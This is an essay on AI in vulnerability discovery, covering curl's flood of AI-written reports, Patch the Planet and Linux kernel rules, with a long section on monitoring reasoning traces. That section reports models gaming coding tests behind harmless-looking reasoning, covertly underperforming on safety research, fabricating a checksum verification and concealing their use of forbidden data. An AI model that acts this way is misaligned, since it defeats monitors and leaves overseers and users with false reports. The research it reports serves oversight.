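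A system called Buttercup did well without any reasoning models. Trail of Bits, a security company, built it for the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the final, systems from seven teams had to find and patch flaws in open-source programs without human help. According to Trail of Bits' *Buttercup*, the system came second in August 2025 and won $3 million. It found 28 vulnerabilities of 20 kinds, with 90% accuracy, at a cost of $181 per contest point.

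Buttercup combines static analysis with fuzzing guided by language models. It reproduces each suspected flaw before reporting it, then checks that its patch fixes the flaw and doesn't break the build. Other software therefore does much of the work that a reasoning model might otherwise do in its trace. For example, the fuzzer searches for the exact input that causes a failure, so the model doesn't have to work it out.

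The contest shows that a system can find and patch vulnerabilities without reasoning models, but it doesn't show that reasoning adds nothing. Trail of Bits doesn't report how Buttercup would have done with a reasoning model in the same role, and non-reasoning models can also write out steps when prompted to. The organisers had planted many of the flaws, and across all the teams, the systems found 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones in 54 million lines of code. Fuzzing works best when a flaw causes a crash or another obvious failure, so the result is weaker evidence about flaws such as a missing permission check.

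EPAM's test is weak evidence to the contrary. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, had the lowest score, at 21%. It was also the oldest of the 15 models, so its age and other differences in training could explain the result.

Mozilla credits both better models and better harnesses for its progress. Once agents could test suspected flaws, even Opus 4.6 found many that were previously unknown. Anthropic notes that Mozilla found over ten times as many bugs with Mythos Preview in Firefox 150 as with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148, but Mozilla had improved its harness and widened the search in the meantime. To measure the model's contribution, Mozilla would have to run both models on the same files with the same harness and budget.

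Reasoning models also differ greatly from one another, as a UK government test of hacking ability showed in December 2026. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Sol is a reasoning model too, so written reasoning alone can't explain the Astra models' success. The network had no deliberately planted way in and was better protected than the small one that Mythos Preview had been the first to beat, in April. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. But the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's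 *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a real, defended company.

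## curl and Patch the Planet: what people do with the reports

Anyone can now have a model review an open-source program, and the program's maintainers receive the results. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a program and code library for transferring data over networks. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, with an estimated 30 billion installations, and no company owns it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) lists seven people on its security team, including Stenberg. Most of the figures on curl come from him, but outsiders can check many of these figures because the project publishes every vulnerability report after handling it.

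### Reports about code that did not exist

curl began rewarding people who reported vulnerabilities in 2019. By July 2025 this bug bounty had led to 81 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $90,000 in payments. It also attracted people who sent in whatever a language model produced. LWN, a news site about open-source software, describes an early report that looked credible and included output from a debugger, a tool for examining a running program. The output was fake, and the function named in the report did not exist in curl.

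Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were AI slop, meaning worthless text from a model, and that only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. At one real vulnerability per 20 reports, the team spent about 30 to 240 hours reviewing reports for each vulnerability it confirmed. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

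Three-quarters of the reports were neither recognisable slop nor real vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected that models had helped to write some of these too.

### Useful reports in the same months

curl received its first accurate report that seemed to come from AI in August 2025, from Google's Big Sleep team. In September the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 suspected flaws, most of them found with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. Stenberg (2025) writes in *A new breed of analyzers* that the length of the list surprised him, because curl already ran six other analysis and fuzzing tools and fixed everything they flagged. The list led to about 50 fixes.

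One of the bugs, a memory leak, had been in the code for over a decade. The analyser also found that curl's code for telnet, an old protocol for remote logins, violated the protocol. Stenberg thinks ZeroPath found so much partly because it reads code without building it first. curl can be built in countless combinations for different systems, and conventional analysers check only the combinations that someone has built.

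Stenberg and a colleague did most of the work on that first list in a couple of days. Even if both worked 12 hours a day, they would have spent about 15 minutes per issue, much less than the team was spending on an ordinary report. By 17 October 2025, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email, the team had worked through 809 suspected issues from ZeroPath and Aisle, another AI security company, and had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them. A low success rate is easier to tolerate when each item is short and comes from someone the team knows.

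The team also kept receiving slop. In one week that December, it received twelve submissions on HackerOne, a website that handles vulnerability reports, and confirmed none of them, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 20 December 2025.

curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026 and moved its reports to GitHub. That worked badly, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards. By then the reports themselves had changed:

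| Period | Security reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2 a week | about 15% |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
| April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | more than 1 a day | not published |

In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that slop was no longer a problem and that almost every report now involved AI. Asked what curl had done differently, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". However, curl had just stopped paying for reports, which may have put off some of the worst reporters. But maintainers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and more than 20 other projects told him they were seeing the same trend, so better tools probably explain most of the change.

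### Why good reports take more work

A real flaw takes a team more work than a bad report, because the team has to fix the flaw and explain it to users rather than just close the report. In his *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026, Stenberg described receiving 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as curl had received in two months two years earlier. He normally works about 50 hours a week, but in *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he was now working more than ever before, almost entirely on security reports, and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. In his *Daniel's week* email of 5 June 2026, he mentioned apologising to contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes.

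That May, someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview ran it on curl and sent the team the results, which included five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three were false positives that described behaviour covered in curl's documentation, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Mythos Preview also listed about 20 other bugs, with hardly any false positives.

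Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mostly marketing, since earlier AI tools had led to more fixes in curl. Those tools searched the code first, though, and the team had already made 200 to 300 fixes as a result. He accepts that this left Mythos Preview with fewer and harder bugs to find.

### One report from arrival to release

On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a use-after-free bug (CVE-2026-92392) in the way curl handles some uploads. Tong had found it with OSS Scanner, a new Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities.

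The report included a packaged environment in which the team could reproduce the fault, and they confirmed it within hours. Building such a demonstration used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a fault, but Stenberg writes in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that it now takes only "a prompt or two".

In the worst case, a malicious server could use the flaw to run its own code on the user's computer. The curl team decided that this required so many unlikely conditions that a crash was more probable. They rated the flaw high instead of critical, but it was still curl's first high-severity vulnerability since October 2023.

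Under curl's disclosure policy, the team fixes a high-severity flaw in a private copy of the code and adds the fix to the public code no more than 48 hours before release, because an earlier change could show attackers where the flaw is. The team uses the time between that change and the release for final tests and reviews.

To disclose a flaw, someone has to write an advisory that describes it, its effects and the versions affected, and work out which change introduced it. curl issues its own CVE numbers. Up to a week before release, the team also warns the people who package curl for Linux and other operating systems.

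The fixed version came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report. Stenberg had shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six because of this flaw, but didn't want to go faster and risk new mistakes. The same release fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

### Which steps the models have made cheaper

A larger batch of findings gives a better idea of how much work is left for people. After curl joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic sent it 45 suspected vulnerabilities on 5 November, each with a demonstration and many with a proposed patch. The team reached these verdicts:

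| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The change proposed in the last finding would have created the vulnerability it was supposed to remove. But 41 of the 45 findings pointed to something that needed fixing, so the scanner was much better at finding faults than at identifying which were vulnerabilities. Stenberg notes that human reporters find this hard too. curl had also recently tightened its definition of a low-severity vulnerability, so the team might have accepted more of these findings a year earlier.

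Reports are hard to judge partly because whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends on what the project promises its users. For example, curl's team usually doesn't count a crash caused by a malicious server as a vulnerability if the server can do nothing worse, because such a server can already disrupt a transfer by stalling. The team also tends to reject flaws that appear only when a program uses the library in a way the documentation rules out. A model that doesn't apply these rules will report many flaws that the team then has to downgrade.

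Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. AI-written reports are often repetitive and hundreds of lines long. Stenberg asks people who submit reports to write the first paragraph themselves, partly to check that they understand the flaw. When he described the November batch, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing.

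An argument over severity can also go on long after the fix. In December 2025 the team fixed a fault in how curl checked certain unusual server names, but decided not to give it a CVE number because it was so unlikely to matter. The reporter appealed to MITRE. Stenberg had to explain the decision three times before MITRE upheld it on 24 June, more than six months after the fix.

### A month off, then a public queue

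curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. One person emailed Stenberg anyway, and he ignored the message. The maintainers went back to reviewing features and improving neglected parts of the code, and some took holidays. Paying customers kept their support during the break, which gave other companies a reason to sign up, but none did.

The break did not solve the problem. Since 26 October the team has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, and keeps only the more serious ones private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Stenberg hopes other people will help assess the reports and check the fixes before each release. Researchers already use models to look for mistakes in curl's security fixes as soon as the team announces them, so a public process might catch those mistakes earlier. Public reporting also gives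 attackers more time to use a flaw before users get the fix, a risk Stenberg accepts for flaws that are hard to exploit.

By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. The bounty had taken six years to reach the same number.

### Engineers who bring patches

Patch the Planet tries to do more of this work before a report reaches the maintainers. OpenAI announced the programme on 22 June 2026 with Trail of Bits, the security company that built Buttercup. Its engineers first ask a project's maintainers what help they want. They then search the code with OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber. They reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, correct the severity and prepare a patch. Maintainers decide which patches to accept. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that the models produce many false positives, which could add to maintainers' backlogs without this review.

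According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*, even simple AI tools are good at spotting duplicate reports. Judging severity is harder, because models without guidance tend to rate everything as critical. The best remedy was to give the model the project's own description of what counts as a vulnerability, which greatly reduced false positives for one Python cryptography library.

In its first week, Patch the Planet covered 19 projects and found hundreds of bugs. The engineers opened 64 pull requests, and maintainers merged 37 of them. The engineers also filed 51 public issues, 19 of which were closed with a fix. The merged changes include new tests, automated checks and other improvements, so 37 isn't the number of vulnerabilities fixed. The public figures also leave out private reports. For example, the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web programs, wrote and merged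 fixes for eight privately reported issues within hours.

curl was one of the 19 projects, and its maintainers' verdict was more modest. A Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on the code and produced 22 issues. The team treated one as a vulnerability, and the others were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 12 June 2026. One in 22 is a lower share than curl was getting from ordinary reports that spring, though the engineer may not have presented every issue as a vulnerability. The false positives show that an expert's review doesn't catch everything, probably because some of the judgement depends on knowing the project.

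Trail of Bits has since published these totals for 72 codebases:

| Status | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All reported issues | 2,055 | 100% |
| No patch written | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch waiting to be merged | 207 | 10% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |

Most of the issues don't have a patch, even with engineers writing them. The dashboard describes the 1,376 issues without patches as confirmed, but that number is the total minus the issues with patches. Trail of Bits notes on a slightly earlier version that the total includes reports closed during triage, so some of the 1,376 may be false positives. The list may also contain duplicates, because two entries for Scapy, a tool for examining network traffic, have nearly identical titles about the same kind of shortened message.

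The merged share is about twice the 12% of reported flaws that maintainers had patched in Anthropic's own open-source search, according to its November figures. The programmes count different things. Projects also apply to join Patch the Planet, so their maintainers may be more ready to act on what it finds.

The maintainers' comments that Trail of Bits publishes are all favourable, which is expected on a page inviting other projects to apply, but they show what the maintainers valued. One writes that other AI-generated reports are usually right that there is a bug but almost always wrong about the project's security model, whereas these reports described the threat realistically and came with patches that needed only small changes. The programme found nine more vulnerabilities in four days in another maintainer's project, which had already had a security audit and many AI scans. A third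 maintainer expects to take a while to get through all the findings.

OpenAI and Trail of Bits both have a commercial interest in the programme. OpenAI sells the models and Codex Security. It gives participating projects ChatGPT Pro, API credits and conditional access to Codex Security. Trail of Bits sells the kind of expertise the programme demonstrates.

curl has a similar but longer-running arrangement with Aisle, whose engineers have also written dozens of changes to curl. Their work has led to 35 CVEs, more than anyone else has found in the project, and Stenberg reports only good experiences with them. Aisle sells security tools too, but its results in curl suggest that a company can find many flaws without overwhelming the maintainers if its own people check the findings and help with the fixes.

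### More flaws, or more people looking?

curl's record year is part of a much wider rise. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. In October alone, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Microsoft also credits language models for the volume.

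In curl, at least some of the increase comes from old flaws. According to curl's record, CVE-2026-11856, a medium-severity flaw fixed in June, dates back to version 7.10.6, released in 2003. It was in the code throughout the years when curl published far fewer CVEs. The July break is another reason not to treat the number of reports as a measure of security. Reports fell almost to zero that month because the team stopped accepting them, but the flaws remained in the code.

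Programmers are also adding new flaws. OpenAI reported five exploitable vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Three were only days old when they were found and fixed. Some new flaws will be in code that models wrote, since SusVibes showed how often such code works but is still vulnerable. The yearly totals don't separate new flaws from old ones. Separating them would require tracing a large sample of CVEs to the changes that introduced them, as curl does for its own.

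Rewriting old programs in a safer language wouldn't remove most of these flaws either. Stenberg estimates that a language like Rust would probably have prevented 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, or 17%. Two groups have published AI-assisted rewrites of curl in Rust this year. One rewrite took about three weeks, and it lacks the fixes for about 200 bugs that curl's developers made during that time.

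Clubic puts the share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, much the same as before. If the total has more than doubled and the share has stayed the same, the number of exploited flaws has more than doubled too, to about 1,400. Attackers may also start exploiting some of the newer flaws later.

Reporting and fixing an old flaw makes software safer only once users install the new version. Stenberg points out that every curl CVE creates work for security teams around the world, which is one reason he resists issuing them for flaws that could almost never cause harm. Attackers can use the same models to find flaws before the fixes arrive.

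Some people expect the number of findings to level off within a few years, as happened with fuzzing, but the timing is hard to predict. In October 2025 Stenberg believed that the team had made most of the easy fixes and that further AI scans of curl were bringing diminishing returns, but the following year the team confirmed more vulnerabilities than ever.

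## OpenAI's monitoring study: whether reviewers can rely on written reasoning

curl's maintainers check a vulnerability report by reproducing the flaw, however convincing the explanation that comes with it. Reviewers could skip some of this work if a model's reasoning trace were a reliable record of what it did and why. OpenAI examined part of this question in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, March 2025), a study of a reasoning model that gamed its coding tests. A second model, the monitor, tried to detect the gaming from the first model's reasoning or from its actions alone.

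Gaming a test means making it pass without doing the task properly. Suppose the tests for the online shop's surname search only enter "Smith". A program that returns Smith's orders whatever the user types would pass them all, and a reviewer might miss the shortcut in a long change. A line in the trace such as "the tests only use Smith, so I can return that list" would give the monitor much more evidence of the shortcut.

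OpenAI concluded that a model's reasoning traces can reveal when it is gaming tests, and that monitors do better with traces than with actions alone. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarises the 2025 study as also finding that penalising bad reasoning during training made the traces less informative, because the model still gamed its tests but wrote reasoning that looked harmless.

According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), Baker and colleagues also argued that researchers should measure monitorability rather than faithfulness. Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Nobody can yet read that process well enough to check this directly. Monitorability is easier to test because it only requires that a reader can use the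 trace to detect a particular behaviour. A trace could leave out most of what happened inside the model and still mention a shortcut the model took.

The 2025 study is now history, since OpenAI has replaced its models several times. Newer measurements give a more mixed picture.

### What a monitor gains from the trace

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, compares the reasoning traces of Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model performed a range of tasks, and a monitor then answered a question about what the model had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer or whether it had gamed a coding task. The monitor, also GPT-5.6 Sol, was given only the trace, only the actions and final output, or everything.

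OpenAI's score rewards a monitor both for catching real cases and for clearing innocent ones. In its basic form, it is:

```
score = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared
```

A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores zero.

Monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and longer traces generally helped. But Astra's traces were less useful than Sol's at most lengths. Astra tended to write shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence, and more of its traces were empty or nearly empty. At medium reasoning effort, it scored lower than Sol on almost every kind of task. The difference narrowed when Astra wrote more, so teams that plan to read traces have some reason to choose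 a higher effort setting.

The wording of the traces also mattered. In a set called Impossible Coding Tasks, both models sometimes used a workaround to get past a constraint. Sol's traces tended to describe this openly as bypassing the constraint, while Astra's often presented the workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI doesn't treat Astra's wording as clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but a reviewer skimming the trace could easily miss the workaround.

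A more open trace can also lead a monitor to raise false alarms. Some traces on these tasks included temporary hacks that Sol later removed, and the monitor wrongly flagged the finished work. A human reviewer could make the same mistake by reacting to an idea that never reached the finished code.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges the decline in monitorability and calls for checks on models that go beyond reading the trace. It also reports that, in a simulation using over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. If those flags depended partly on the traces, some of the difference could come from Astra's traces revealing less.

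### Can a reader follow the trace?

Emmons and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, split readability into two parts. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that the person would need to reach the same answer. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each trace from 0 to 4 on both, using difficult questions that the models had answered correctly. As percentages of the maximum, the results were:

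| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These scores are high partly because of what they measure. A confused argument can still get full marks for legibility, and the researchers left out every question that a model got wrong. This suited their aim of finding out whether successful reasoning appears in the text, but reviewers most need help with the failures. The questions came from mathematics, science and puzzles, not code review. The scores came from a Gemini model, and Google also develops Gemini, although the researchers checked that the scoring model noticed when they scrambled traces or removed steps.

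*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* studied school mathematics, where a program can check the steps in a model's written reasoning. It found that correct answers often came with invalid traces, and more often on harder problems.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested the readability of reasoning traces by having small models use them. A trace that skips steps helps a weaker model less. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They then gave two small models progressively longer opening sections of each trace and measured how often the small models reached the right answer.

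GPT-OSS 120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, but its traces ranked eleventh for usefulness to the small models. It had scored 99.7% for legibility in the DeepMind test. A trace can be readable to a strong model and still leave out steps that a weaker reader needs.

Roytburg and colleagues' ranking only partly supports their conclusion that the best-performing models produce the least useful traces. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the four most accurate models, yet their traces ranked first and third for usefulness. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and usefulness was a fairly weak −0.39. The small models, with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, are also poor stand-ins for an experienced programmer.

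The more useful traces tended to be long. OpenReasoning-32B, which ranked second, wrote 5,716 tokens on average, while Gemma-3-12B, which ranked seventh, wrote 686. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 17 minutes to read the longer trace and two minutes to read the shorter one, and more time to check the reasoning.

The readability of written reasoning can also change from one release to the next. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the thinking text of Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. It was often full of jargon or written like a telegram, and a few passages were almost completely illegible. During some long training runs, the model used invented terms, odd punctuation and emojis, then usually returned to normal prose shortly before it called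 a tool or replied to a person. A user who saw only the reply could not have known that the reasoning was unreadable.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that illegible and unfaithful thinking was less common than in Mythos 5, though slightly more common than in Opus 5. The quality of traces can therefore improve or decline between models, so a team that relies on them would have to check again with each new model.

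### Why many products show only a summary

Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude and Gemini out of their study because those models' interfaces returned only summaries of the reasoning. Length is one reason to summarise reasoning. Treude and Kula propose short summaries that highlight the important decisions, with the detailed reasoning available to anyone who wants it.

Developers probably also have commercial reasons not to publish full traces, because traces are good training material. In the SecPI study, researchers fine-tuned another model on DeepSeek-R1's traces and answers for less than $100 and made its code more secure. A company that published its best model's full traces would help competitors do something similar.

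Showing customers the full trace could also make it less useful for monitoring. If they see every clumsy or alarming sentence, the developer has a reason to train the model to write more presentable ones. OpenAI's 2025 result suggests that this kind of training can change what the trace reveals without changing what the model does. If the developer shows customers a summary instead, it can tidy the summary without training the model to change the trace.

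But a summary can lose evidence that a reviewer needs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that it may drop doubts, changes of direction and corrections, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. They did not measure how often this happens. In the SecReason study, for example, a summary might have mentioned the faulty web address check but left out the model's earlier note about the characters that the check failed to block.

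### Do traces mention what influenced the answer?

One way to test a reasoning trace is to add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer and see whether the trace mentions it. Li and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 398 multiple-choice questions, with and without a statement that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. In one history question, the model correctly linked a speech by Pope Urban II to pilgrimage. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor preferred an answer about trade routes, the model switched to that answer.

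The model chose the expert's wrong option on 112 questions. It had answered 48 of these correctly without the hint, so the hint probably changed those answers. In a smaller set of traces selected for closer study, 73% mentioned the expert's opinion, and the rest gave no sign of it. In software, an agent might accept a senior developer's mistaken diagnosis in a bug report and present its fix as the result of its own analysis.

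A trace can mention an influence without showing how much difference it made. Li and colleagues tried seven ways of locating the hint's effect inside the model, but none isolated a compact mechanism that they could compare with the written reasoning. They also tested a monitor that correctly sorted 22 cases into changed and unchanged answers, but a simple rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the test doesn't show that the trace helped.

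OpenAI found omissions in Astra's traces too. In a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, researchers changed the prompt in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces appeared independent of the change. Astra's final answers disclosed more about the influence than Sol's did, so a reviewer who reads only the trace can also miss evidence of it.

Anthropic has searched its models' internal activity for unstated reasons for their behavior. In some cases, Mythos 5 stopped a task early and its internal activity pointed to fatigue or a limited token budget as the reason, though the model mentioned neither. In others, it made up the contents of missing inputs, and its internal activity indicated that it did so knowingly. These methods are imprecise, and Anthropic does not say how common these cases are.

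Models can also fail to disclose where their answers came from. The agent in Endor Labs' audit, for example, described a copied fix as confirmation of its own reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, all the Claude models occasionally concealed that they had seen data they had been told not to use, and they were less likely to admit using it when the question called this cheating. Mythos 5 was much more likely than earlier models to volunteer that it had seen leaked information. Anthropic later found that in a coding environment, Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than Opus 5 to use leaked answers without telling the user, but about as likely as other earlier models.

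Even so, a separate experiment on security questions suggests some connection between what the DeepSeek model wrote in its traces and how it reached its verdicts. Li and colleagues identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied statements identifying a vulnerability. When they suppressed it, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases for each of five random patterns. The difference was of borderline statistical significance.

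OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that, on matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

### Checks that exist only in the reasoning

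A reviewer may care less about hidden influences than about whether the code does what the reasoning describes. In the November 2026 study by Mahmud and colleagues, small models often described checks that were missing from their code. The researchers also compared these functions with ones whose reasoning mentioned no check:

| Instruction | Functions with a check, if the reasoning mentioned one | Functions with a check, if it did not |
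|---|---|---|
| Write C++ code | 33.5% | 12.9% |
| Write secure C++ code | 49.9% | 16.7% |

A function was about three times as likely to contain a check if its explanation mentioned one, so the reasoning was informative. The figures exclude functions that were empty or contained only a placeholder comment.

One of the models, Qwen 1.5B, had to write a function that validates the HTML of a website. In its reasoning, it described checking that the HTML was well formed and scanning it for harmful content, and named two software libraries for the job. But the function contained only comments and `return true`, so it would accept any page. It compiled without errors and would have passed a functional test that used only valid pages.

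The table may make the code look better than it was, because the researchers' search counted any recognised check, even if the reasoning described a different one. The explanations were also short texts written on request, not the long traces of a leading reasoning model.

However, larger models sometimes describe checks that never happened. In one case during Anthropic's internal use, Mythos 5 could not find a software package's checksum, a code that lets users confirm that nobody has altered a file, so it made up the verification. Anthropic found security-related fabrications like this in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, but a developer who believed this one could have installed an unverified package.

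### A wrong argument that convinced three judges

Reading the code as well as the trace should solve many of these problems, but only if the reviewer can judge the argument. Li and colleagues tested this with security analyses written by three open reasoning models. For each piece of code, the models had to determine whether it had a vulnerability, what kind it was and whether anyone could exploit it. A jury of three OpenAI models received the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, and classified each analysis by majority vote as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

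Even with the reference answer, the jury did poorly. For the smallest of the three models, the jury's verdict matched the human label in 42% of 59 cases, while calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. Across all three models, the jury recognised only four of the 34 analyses that people had labelled incorrect. When the researchers required it to quote evidence from the code for each condition of a vulnerability, it instead accepted almost nothing.

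In one case, the code reserved memory for two copies of a piece of text. In simplified form, it was:

```
buffer = allocate(2 * strlen(text) + 1)
strcpy(buffer, text)    // first copy
strcat(buffer, text)    // second copy
```

In C, a null character marks the end of a text. According to the model's explanation, a null character in the middle of the text would make `strlen` return too small a length, so the copies would overflow the buffer. But `strcpy` and `strcat` stop at the same null character as `strlen`. If the null character comes after two letters, the program reserves five bytes, exactly enough for two copies of those letters and a final null character. All three judges accepted the model's explanation, but both human reviewers rejected it.

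The model may have reasoned exactly as it wrote and been wrong, so the jury's failure doesn't show that the trace was unfaithful. A more detailed trace might not have helped, because the judges already had everything they needed to find the mistake.

Two human reviewers given the same material reached moderate agreement, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The jury, made up of GPT-5.4, a smaller version of it and GPT-4.1, scored only about 0.15 with either reviewer, though newer models may do better. Li and colleagues note that once monitors may be better than human experts, agreement with people will no longer be enough to prove a verdict right, and researchers will need other evidence, such as the result of running the reported exploit.

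### More accurate, or only more trusting?

There is little evidence on how explanations affect human reviewers. Both reviewers in Li and colleagues' study had the trace, so the results don't show whether the reviewers would have done better or worse without it. Treude and Kula argue from examples and ran no experiment. Bun's reviewers were models that never saw the author's reasoning, and Sumner did not compare them with reviewers that did.

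Research on AI assistants gives some reason for concern. Mahmud and colleagues cite a user study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident in it. They also cite a study of 58 students writing C, in which an assistant raised the rate of critical bugs by no more than 10%. Both studies looked at people writing code, so they are only indirect evidence about people who read an explanation while reviewing a change.

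A direct test would give reviewers the same set of changes, some of them vulnerable, and randomly assign each change no explanation, a summary or the full trace. It would record the reviewers' verdicts, confidence and time taken. If explanations raised confidence equally for safe and vulnerable changes, they would be making reviewers more trusting but not more accurate. Some explanations would have to be plausible but wrong, like the one about null characters, because those are the most likely to do harm.

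Models reviewing code or other work may also be biased by knowing who wrote it, apart from any explanation the author gives. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. This is another reason to give an AI reviewer only the information it needs.

### What a reviewer can use

Traces are probably most useful for finding things to check. In an example from Treude and Kula, Gemini had to add a PDF report to a program and recommended the PyFPDF library. Gemini wrote in its trace that it chose this library because the request looked simple, and that it might have chosen another for complex layouts, images or tables. A developer who knew that the reports would soon need charts could reject the recommendation at once, without deciding whether the trace faithfully described how the model chose.

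Software could do some of the checking. Mahmud and colleagues suggest showing evidence from the code next to the reasoning, or automatically holding back a function whose reasoning mentions a check that the code lacks. This would have caught the HTML function that always returned true, but not the faulty argument about null characters, because a reviewer had to know how the C functions work to spot that error.

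More specific statements are easier to check. If the trace for the online shop's search page includes a reference to a parameterised query, a reviewer can find that line in the code within seconds, but if it contains only the claim that the input is safe, the reviewer still has to do the whole security review.

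## The Linux kernel policy and the EU Cyber Resilience Act: who answers for the code

A model can't take responsibility for a faulty change, even if it can explain the change. Under the policy of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the person who submits a change is responsible for it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places legal duties on whoever markets the finished product. Kernel maintainers can enforce their policy only by refusing code, whereas the Act also provides for fines.

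### What a kernel contributor certifies

Each change to the kernel carries a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. By adding it, the person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the kernel documentation, bars AI agents from adding this line because only humans can legally certify the statement. Anyone who submits AI-generated code must review all of it, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution.

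A companion document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, applies when a tool wrote a meaningful part of a change, even if the tool doesn't use a language model. The guidelines cover a new sorting function written by a chatbot, but not a spelling correction or a completed variable name. Contributors must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review. Maintainers may also treat a tool-generated change like any other, ask for extra tests, or review it after human-written work.

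AI assistants that look for bugs have more detailed instructions. They must try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, write a fix and check that it works. They must also state what they could not build or test, and never send a report themselves. A person reviews their judgement of whether the bug is a vulnerability. If contributors follow these steps, maintainers should receive fewer of the unverified reports that took up so much of the curl team's time.

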